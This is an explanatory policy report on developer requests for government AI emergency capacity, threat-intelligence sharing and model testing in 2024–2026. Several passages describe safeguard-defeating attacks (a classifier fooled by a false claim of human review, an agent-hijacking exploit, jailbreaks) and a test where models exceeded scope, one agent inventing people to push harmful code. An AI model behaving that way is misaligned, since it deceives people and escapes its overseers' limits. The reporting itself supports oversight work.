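# What frontier AI developers asked governments to build for AI emergencies, 2024–2026

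## What is emergency capacity for AI, and how do developers ask governments for it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. The policy documents of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, matter most here, but Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have also taken positions. From 2024 to 2026, these companies asked governments, mostly the US government, to prepare for national emergencies caused or worsened by AI. They wanted secure lines to the intelligence agencies, government testing of models, incident reporting and response plans. Some later wanted the government to have legal power to stop a model as well.

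Emergency capacity for AI is the staff, facilities, information and plans that a government needs to notice an AI emergency and respond quickly. The emergencies developers had in mind include an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid, a biological weapon built with a model's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or operator in ways they cannot readily stop.

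Five public bodies recur in the requests:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on technology and ran the 2025 public consultation on the administration's AI Action Plan.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that went by the name AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models for dangers to national security.
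- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and can order security measures on the government's military and intelligence computer systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and works with the companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was also an AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the British government.

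### The three capacities

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) gives the most useful breakdown of emergency capacity. The paper, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides that capacity into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

Situational awareness means knowing what the newest models can do and what that implies for security. The standard example is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the future CAISI access to their models before launch. Abilities in a leading American model reliably appear soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable ones, so early testing also gives biodefense and cybersecurity agencies some time to prepare.

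Policy agility is the ability to change rules, or use existing powers, roughly as fast as the technology changes. A federal regulation typically takes two to three years, but agencies can act faster. In 2024, after the maker of a widely used VPN (software for remote access to office networks) disclosed a critical flaw, CISA gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect the product. Egan and colleagues found that the Action Plan of July 2025 improved coordination between agencies but had no mechanism for changing policy quickly when an AI model crossed a dangerous threshold. They proposed policy playbooks, which would set out in advance the legal powers available in each scenario and the officials to notify.

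Incident response means containing an event and learning from it. In June 2024 a CISA-led group ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through a simulated AI incident. The FBI and NSA took part alongside Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Palantir, with observers from four allied countries. CISA drew on that exercise and another in September for its January 2025 playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

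By late 2025, the US had a little of each capacity. CAISI's budget for fiscal 2025 was between $10 million and $20 million, compared with $88 million for UK AISI the following year. Egan and colleagues thought CAISI needed $59.2 million a year and a staff of 100. Pay was also an obstacle. The highest salary for an AI evaluation job in the relevant federal budget request was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for jobs on its evaluation team.

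### Capacity is not authority

Capacity lets a government know what is happening and respond. Authority is the legal power to make a company hand over information or submit to a test, or to block the training or release of a model. The distinction matters because developers often supported capacity while resisting authority.

The clearest case is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, 2026, shortly after a White House executive order on advanced AI. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers. It also accepted that the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. But CAISI would have no power to stop a release based on the results, because its job was "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline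 for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an outside reading of OpenAI's proposal, called Anthropic's sharply different because it would let the government block or reverse a deployment. Anthropic (2026) presented this power as a range of options for policymakers, included court review among the possible checks, and said policymakers could start with something lighter.

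In practice, capacity and authority overlap. Some situational awareness probably requires authority, because a government that can only ask for information learns only what companies choose to tell it. Egan and colleagues noted that one frontier developer had reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, since doing so might expose it to liability and regulation. They also pointed to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks but had no subpoena power. When it looked into Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications networks, companies became reluctant to share information.

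The federal government has had such powers over AI companies, on and off. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows the president to subpoena information from industry for national defense. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the act's key provisions lapsed that September.

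A government can also have the authority to act in an AI emergency without the capacity to assess the danger. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the likely legal basis, export control law, at least plausible. But the two sides disagreed about the danger. A tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic said it exposed a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government had the power to get a model switched off within hours, but it lacked an assessment of the danger that both sides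 would accept. Producing one is a job for a well-equipped testing body.

### Whose word is "emergency"?

Analysts use the word "emergency" about AI more than developers do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) mentions "emergency response teams", but only in a list of things that made the internet safe enough to use, which it offers as a model for what AI will need. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses the word about public health, in a passage on hardening hospitals' and responders' infrastructure against biological attack. OpenAI's blueprint refers to "resilience" and "incidents". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did write of AI emergencies. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary of that work by the law firm Burges Salmon, the think tank wanted ministers to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions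 and restrict access to models during a crisis.

The word "emergency" has some legal weight in the United States, where declaring a national emergency lets the president invoke more than 130 statutory powers, most of them otherwise dormant. The word therefore suggests government orders, whereas "resilience" suggests budgets and plans. We can only guess whether the developers had this in mind, but the category fits what they asked for. Anthropic argued for acting early because stockpiles, surveillance systems and response capacity "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis".

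### How developers ask, and how far to believe them

The most official route is a formal comment, a written answer to a government's public request for views. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued such a request in February 2025 to prepare the AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied, according to Just Security. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported nonprofit, also replied, but its comment is weaker evidence of any single company's views because it has several members to satisfy.

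Comments are public and dated, so a company can expect people to quote them back at it. Companies also write them to please a particular reader. OpenAI (2025) put a quotation from President Trump about America's "global dominance" at the top of its letter, and Anthropic (2025) declared its support for American "dominance and leadership" in its first sentence. Comments are informative where they say things the reader may not have wanted to hear. For example, Anthropic asked the new administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, created under President Biden, and cited its own 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation* to support eventually requiring developers to test for national security risks.

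The effect of the comments is harder to judge. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that helped run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses, and OpenAI's letter allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the Action Plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. That may well be true, but other respondents could have made the same suggestions.

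A company has more freedom in a policy blueprint because it chooses the questions. Blueprints vary greatly in how much they commit a company to. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to challenge them. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics saw the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, read it partly as marketing by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's later treatment of one proposal supports the skeptics. The April paper raised the idea of model-containment playbooks, which are plans for limiting the harm from a dangerous model already in the world. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked only that agencies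 study whether these and other proposals were feasible. The rest of the June blueprint deserves more weight because it is specific enough to compare with a bill.

Executives' essays are looser in form but sometimes contain firmer commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published one alongside the company's framework. The accompanying policy page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, states with little hedging that government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four named California bills on OpenAI's behalf and admitted that the company had previously declined to back some of them. Endorsing bill text is about as clear as a public position gets, but this endorsement came after all four bills had passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

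Testimony to Congress has the advantage that witnesses face questions they did not choose, and lying is a crime. Executives have used it largely to convey how serious the matter is. Amodei's warning to senators in 2023 that AI posed "a grave threat to U.S. national security" and the call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2025 for "humility and some caution" did not specify what to build.

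Developers also lobby officials and legislators in private. Lobbying probably reveals the most about what a company wants, because it concerns the wording of real bills, but it leaves the least documentation. Federal disclosure forms show how much was spent and which bills were discussed, but not which side the company took.

It is reasonable to give a statement more weight the more the company would give up if the government agreed. A request for a bigger CAISI deserves little weight, since taxpayers would pay for it. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime needs does not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. A statement deserves more weight if the company accepts a legal duty, and still more if it accepts that an official may halt its product. Even then, a document shows only the company's position on that date,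 and positions can change, as OpenAI's did on the California bills.

The main documents are these:

| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary agreement |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, *The case for targeted regulation* | Policy post |
| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, comment to OSTP | Formal comment |
| March 13, 2025 | OpenAI, comment to OSTP | Formal comment |
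| March 2025 | Google, comment to OSTP | Formal comment |
| March 14, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, comment to OSTP | Formal comment, industry body |
| May 2025 | Altman, Senate Commerce Committee | Testimony |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* | Policy post |
| November 6, 2025 | OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations* | Policy post |
| April 6, 2026 | OpenAI, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* | Blueprint |
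| June 2, 2026 | OpenAI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* | Blueprint |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic, *Advanced AI Framework* | Blueprint |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Executive's essay |
| September 9, 2026 | Lehane, *The AI policy window is open* | Executive's essay |

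## What channels did developers want for sharing threat intelligence with governments?

In their March 2025 comments to the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for access to what the intelligence agencies know about threats to AI companies. Anthropic proposed a standing exchange in which companies would both supply and receive information. OpenAI wanted the government to give companies classified intelligence as one benefit of joining a voluntary partnership. By 2026 Anthropic was asking for several more specialized channels, and the companies were already sharing information with one another about Chinese developers copying their models.

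### The March 2025 requests

In a passage on protecting American AI labs from theft and misuse, Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies. These would be similar to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. The channels would carry ordinary cyber threat intelligence, such as the internet addresses that hackers use, and reports of malicious use of models, "especially by foreign actors", that companies or the government had observed. Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances so that enough people at the companies could use the channels.

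Anthropic also wanted AI companies to work with the intelligence agencies to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities. The work would include partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This goes well beyond the role of an ISAC, through which banks, for example, warn each other about hackers but do not usually help intelligence agencies assess foreign competitors' products. AI developers have relevant expertise. Anthropic had tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it answered most questions about biological weaponization even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. But developers also have a stake in the agencies' conclusions. Anthropic wanted intelligence on foreign AI partly to support export controls on advanced chips, which it favored and which hold back its Chinese competitors.

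A week later Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, asked the government to provide American AI companies with "tools and classified threat intelligence". The intelligence would cover dangers that frontier models make worse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and threats from foreign states, such as Chinese economic espionage. OpenAI proposed a single "front door" to the government, overseen by the Commerce Department, whereas Anthropic wanted to communicate directly with the intelligence agencies. Companies could also use the front door to keep officials informed about AI risks, but on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". OpenAI tied the arrangement to relief from state AI laws.

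Neither request would have placed much burden on the company making it, because receiving intelligence is a benefit and neither company proposed a duty to send any. Anthropic's version committed companies to slightly more, because an exchange on the ISAC model fails if members only receive information.

### What an ISAC does

ISACs date from 1998, when a directive from President Clinton encouraged critical infrastructure industries to set them up. The electricity industry's center, the E-ISAC, serves utilities across North America. A utility that finds a suspicious email or malicious software can post the details to a members' portal. The center's analysts compare the report with others and with government warnings, remove anything that identifies the victim, and alert the other members. A small utility can then learn about an attack method before attackers target that utility.

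The structure of the E-ISAC is relevant to what AI developers asked for. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs the center and also enforces mandatory standards for the power grid. It keeps the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff so that a utility can describe an attack without worrying that it is giving evidence to its regulator.

The center also manages a program that lets utilities benefit from classified intelligence without requiring everyone who benefits to have a security clearance. Participating utilities install sensors that copy data about their network traffic to a national laboratory. Analysts there check the data against classified information and send back unclassified warnings. An AI developer could do something similar with records of suspicious accounts.

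### How a classified channel works

Both the sender and the recipient need security clearances to use a classified channel. A company cannot clear its own employees. A government agency has to agree that they need access, and investigators then check their finances, criminal records and foreign contacts, which can take months. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. Even cleared employees may see only the information their work requires.

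Classified information also has to stay in approved rooms and on approved networks. The most sensitive intelligence is kept in sensitive compartmented information facilities, which are built to resist eavesdropping and where visitors leave their phones outside. Messages travel over government networks separate from the public internet, such as SIPRNet for secret material and JWICS for top secret. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found that few AI companies had the cleared staff or secure facilities to handle classified intelligence.

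In practice, the agency has most of the control over exchanges of classified intelligence because it decides what to release and to whom, although in principle a person with a security clearance at either the company or the agency can start one. A company can always report what it has seen by unclassified means, but it cannot request classified information that it does not know exists. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specified who could start an exchange or whether an agency would have to reply.

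The rules on passing information along probably matter most. A cleared analyst at an AI company is not allowed to share classified information with an uncleared colleague, even the engineer who could block the attacker. Agencies partly solve this by writing a version of a report that omits how they got the information, so that the analyst can share that version more widely. Unclassified warnings often carry a traffic-light label, ranging from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

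CNAS recommended sharing most threat intelligence in unclassified form, as the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center does with defense contractors. The government would sponsor clearances for only a few threat-intelligence and trust-and-safety staff at the big developers and cloud companies, so that they could receive material that agencies could not make safe to release. This seems more practical than a mainly classified channel, because most of the people who would act on a warning will never have a clearance.

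### The companies' own exchange

While Anthropic and OpenAI were writing to the White House, they were also setting up a channel with their competitors. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explained, it covers three kinds of information:

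- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind such attempts
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking or a model's ability to act autonomously

Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. For example, a company could use a jailbreak shared by a competitor to test its own safeguards, but not to improve its product in other ways. The Forum also created legal and technical measures to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

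In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It gave no figures, so it is hard to know how often members share.

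The arrangement did not include governments. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still described sharing with government partners as something to "explore". The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that individual developers had their own voluntary channels to CAISI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because using established relationships would be faster. On June 10 Anthropic, a Forum member, published a framework that proposed several new channels.

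### Reporting distillation

One of Anthropic's new channels concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is over competitors who distill those models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 1% to DeepSeek.

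Anthropic argued that copying a model creates a security risk because the copy gains the original's abilities but probably not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can use those abilities. Copying also hurts the original developer commercially, because it lets a competitor avoid much of the cost of development.

Sharing is useful against distillation because no one company sees all of it. CNAS described how someone copying a model this way can spread requests across the developer's own service and several cloud platforms. Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it will not pass their inputs and outputs to model providers, so Anthropic may see little of how Claude is used there. Resellers further disguise the copying by mixing the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent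 accounts at once.

Companies need different help from each other than from the government. To spot a campaign, they have to compare suspicious activity quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is too fast for a channel that depends on clearances and secure rooms. CNAS suggested that companies exchange hashes, digital fingerprints that show when two companies have received the same prompt without revealing its text. To learn who is behind a campaign, companies may need the NSA, which can connect anonymous accounts to foreign organizations.

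Some of this sharing began before Anthropic asked for a formal channel. In February, Anthropic was passing technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Yusuf Mahmood testified that OpenAI delivered a memo on Chinese distillation to a House committee that same month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts at copying. Later that month, the White House promised in a memorandum to tell American companies which foreign actors were involved and what tactics they used, Asia Times reported.

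In June Anthropic proposed formal channels for large developers to report known distillation attacks to a government agency and to each other, along with their methods of detecting and preventing them. Anthropic listed this among the obligations it wanted the law to place on developers, but the wording does not clearly require anyone to use the channels.

Sharing threat intelligence is only part of the defense against distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimated that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers obtained from Claude by around 90 to 99%, though the company called its evidence early. If the estimate holds up, a developer can do a great deal on its own.

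### Biological threats and a single picture of cyber misuse

Anthropic's June framework also called for structured, two-way channels for sharing intelligence on CBRN threats. Governments and AI developers would share with each other, and AI and biotechnology companies could share among themselves, with legal protection for doing so. Two-way sharing makes sense because each side has information the other lacks. For example, an agency may know that a particular group is seeking a pathogen, while a developer may see a user ask a suspicious series of questions about growing one without knowing who the user is.

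Hersman (2026) explained in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* why biology needs its own arrangements. Cyberattacks are common, and the organizations for sharing information about them are fairly well developed, at least for unclassified material. Biological attacks are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly sensitive, and government and industry had no established mechanism for sharing it. Meserole's advice to rely on existing channels is therefore less persuasive for biology than for cybersecurity, the subject of his hearing.

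Hersman attributed the improvised handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 partly to obstacles to sharing information. She proposed a center that would combine government and company information about AI threats.

Anthropic wanted a similar arrangement for cyber operations, with a dedicated threat-intelligence function run in coordination with the intelligence agencies. It would combine developers' records of abuse, government reports and technical data from responses to attacks into "a single picture" of who was misusing or copying frontier cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not specify where in government this team would sit or whether companies would see the result. It also asked policymakers to encourage short-term data retention so that the team would have records to work from. Retaining this data reduces users' privacy, and most of the users in those records will have done nothing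 wrong.

The requests and the Forum's agreement compare as follows:

| Date | Request or arrangement | Direction | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic: classified and unclassified channels | Both ways | Cyber threats and malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: joint monitoring, including Five Eyes partners | Both ways | Adversaries' AI capabilities |
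| March 2025 | Lehane, for OpenAI: classified threat intelligence | Government to companies | Cyber and CBRN risks, foreign espionage |
| March 2025 | Lehane, for OpenAI: voluntary partnership | Mainly companies to government | AI risks and useful capabilities |
| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Between companies | Model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: CBRN channels | Both ways, and between companies | CBRN threats |
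| June 2026 | Anthropic: threat-intelligence function | Companies and agencies to a central team | Misuse and copying of cyber capabilities |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: distillation reporting | Companies to government and to each other | Copying of models |

### Would the channels carry news of a developer's own failures?

The channels Anthropic proposed in 2025 were mainly for sharing intelligence about outside threats, "especially" foreign ones. They could also cover domestic criminals and some failures in a developer's own product, since a report that someone had used Claude to plan an attack would show that Claude's safeguards had failed.

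These channels are much less suited to failures with no attacker. If a model deceived its developer during testing or copied itself to an outside server, with no hacker or malicious user involved, the incident would fall outside what Anthropic listed. The nearest request in its letter was for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what might be needed to keep control of "highly agentic models". OpenAI could have voluntarily reported such a failure through its partnership, whose purpose included informing officials about AI risks.

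Anthropic's 2026 framework addressed the gap through a separate duty to report critical safety incidents rather than through the intelligence channels. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief defended this kind of separation. Sharing is continuous, voluntary and runs in several directions, whereas an incident report is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. The Forum argued that companies would share less if taking part in a sharing forum could trigger a duty to report. The electricity industry keeps its information-sharing center separate from enforcement staff for much the same reason.

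That argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't ensure that governments learn about near misses. The Forum thought voluntary sharing suited near misses better than mandatory reporting. But its own channel reached only other companies, and developers choose what to tell CAISI privately. A government could therefore know a lot about Chinese copying without ever learning that a model had almost escaped its developer's control.

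### The objection to secrecy

Secret channels can also leave Congress and the public uninformed. If a developer warned an agency that its next model could help someone build a weapon, and the agency classified its assessment, most legislators would write AI law without knowing about it. The company and the agency might also decide privately what risk is acceptable, with no outsider able to object.

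Meserole's testimony gives the objection some support, although he did not intend it to. He told the subcommittee that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a trend researchers had been able to forecast, but that policymakers' awareness of that trend had been "relatively low". By then the Forum's agreement was more than a year old and several developers had their own channels to the government, but these arrangements had not kept Congress up to date.

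Defenders of secrecy can reply that some details would help attackers. CNAS warned CAISI against publishing detection methods that copiers could study. Companies may also say less if they expect publicity, and Meserole asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to agencies. Some elected officials can still learn what is kept from the public, since the congressional intelligence committees can receive classified briefings. CNAS wanted any program of clearances for AI companies to operate under existing oversight rules. But committee members cannot repeat what they learn in classified briefings to the colleagues who vote on AI bills.

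Much threat intelligence can be made public. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and described their tactics in a document that anyone could share, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Later that month OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, an account of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would require assessments of such attacks and create a public list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

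All of these disclosures concern wrongdoing by foreign companies, which American developers and agencies are both happy to publicize, so they are weaker evidence that either would volunteer embarrassing news about itself. There are some counterexamples, such as Anthropic's public letter of March 2025, which acknowledged that its newest model had become more capable of supporting parts of biological weapons development.

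Regular reports to Congress would address part of the objection without exposing sensitive details. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber threat data, already requires inspectors general to report every two years on how agencies handle that data. But the law was close to expiring in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted.

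## Who did developers want to test their models for national security risks?

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the US government to test their models, and had let it do so since 2024. They disagreed about how compulsory testing should work. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, without the power to block their release. Anthropic proposed that developers hire independent evaluators, whom a government agency might eventually replace. Either plan would need more people who can test frontier models than CAISI or the private evaluators then had.

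### The first government tests

The two companies' August 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, described the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). CAISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. NIST announced no minimum time for testing and no consequence for a bad result.

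UK AISI had started a little earlier, testing a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 and sharing the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that UK AISI's access was shallow, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. Testers with shallow access may miss abilities that the model refuses to show them but that users later draw out with more time and better techniques.

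In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave each company the findings before its model came out. The institutes asked the models questions, gave them software tools and tasks to complete, and had scientists watch them work. The table compares each model's scores with those of the best older model in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
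|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

Neither model was far ahead of its predecessors, although o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reported a more worrying result: both institutes could get the model to answer requests it should have refused, and CAISI needed only public jailbreaks to do it. In biology, the model usually did much worse than human experts on research questions, but it sometimes beat them when CAISI gave it specialist software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

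These numbers would be hard to turn into a rule about which models are safe to release. The two institutes disagreed about whether o1 was better at hacking than older models. UK AISI's scores also changed between rounds. The best of the four older models it compared with o1 completed 46% of the apprentice-level tasks, up from 36% for the best of the same four a month before. A change in the test setup seems the most likely reason. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), the institutes warned that o1 had trouble using tools and that a better-tuned version might score higher. They called both sets of findings preliminary.

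### Deeper access, and its limits

By 2025 the companies were giving government testers much more than an early copy of a model. On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of the work.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

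UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also shared the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week from May to August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing.

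Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to its classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could defeat an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. Another attack led Anthropic to redesign the architecture of its safeguards.

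The companies chose which examples to publish, and they chose ones they could show they had dealt with. The details are still fairly credible because they are specific and somewhat embarrassing. Both companies also concluded that ongoing work with testers uncovers more than a single test before launch. OpenAI's later proposal is slightly at odds with that conclusion because it centered on a test before launch.

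Giving testers deep access to models carries risks. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking evaluation with internet access enabled and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. It told OpenAI on August 3 that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the scope of the test, according to OpenAI's account of third-party cyber evaluations (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of those actions involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, but a human rejected it. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards.

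A voluntary tester can also lose access. In September Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month the White House wanted a US review before UK AISI tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI had no power to insist on access, though it was probably the most capable government tester in the world at that point. It had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026).

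### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In its letter to the White House, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the 2024 agreements. It wanted NIST to develop national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and Homeland Security, and to write a protocol for running them systematically. It also asked for a federal team with national security knowledge and technical AI skills.

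Anthropic's other request was for classified computing, both in the cloud and on the government's own premises. This matters because good questions for testing a model's knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons may be secret, and officials cannot put secret questions to a model running on a company's ordinary servers.

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, including foreign models released freely online. Developers cooperate with tests of their own models, but DeepSeek had not signed an agreement with CAISI. To test models from companies without such agreements, the government needs its own staff and computers, however much help American companies volunteer.

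OpenAI was less specific about the institution. It proposed a "front door" that the Commerce Department would oversee, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies that chose to take part could have their models tested on secure federal premises, and the government would also check foreign models for back doors. To attract companies, OpenAI suggested offering relief from state laws, easier routes to government contracts, and protection for the information they shared.

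In their letters, the two companies therefore asked for similar facilities but took different positions on mandatory testing. Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was asking Congress for a mandatory evaluation. By then, CAISI had also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its two 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

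### OpenAI's CAISI evaluation, step by step

The blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 has an order to it:

1. Congress gives CAISI a permanent footing and the resources to do the job. The director reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Industry researchers can serve temporary tours of duty there, and national security agencies lend it staff and data on cyber and CBRN threats.
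2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, Congress requires developers to submit their most capable models before public release. The law sets thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation.
3. CAISI examines what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains when the two are combined. It then recommends changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It has to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded.
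5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer may release the model anyway.

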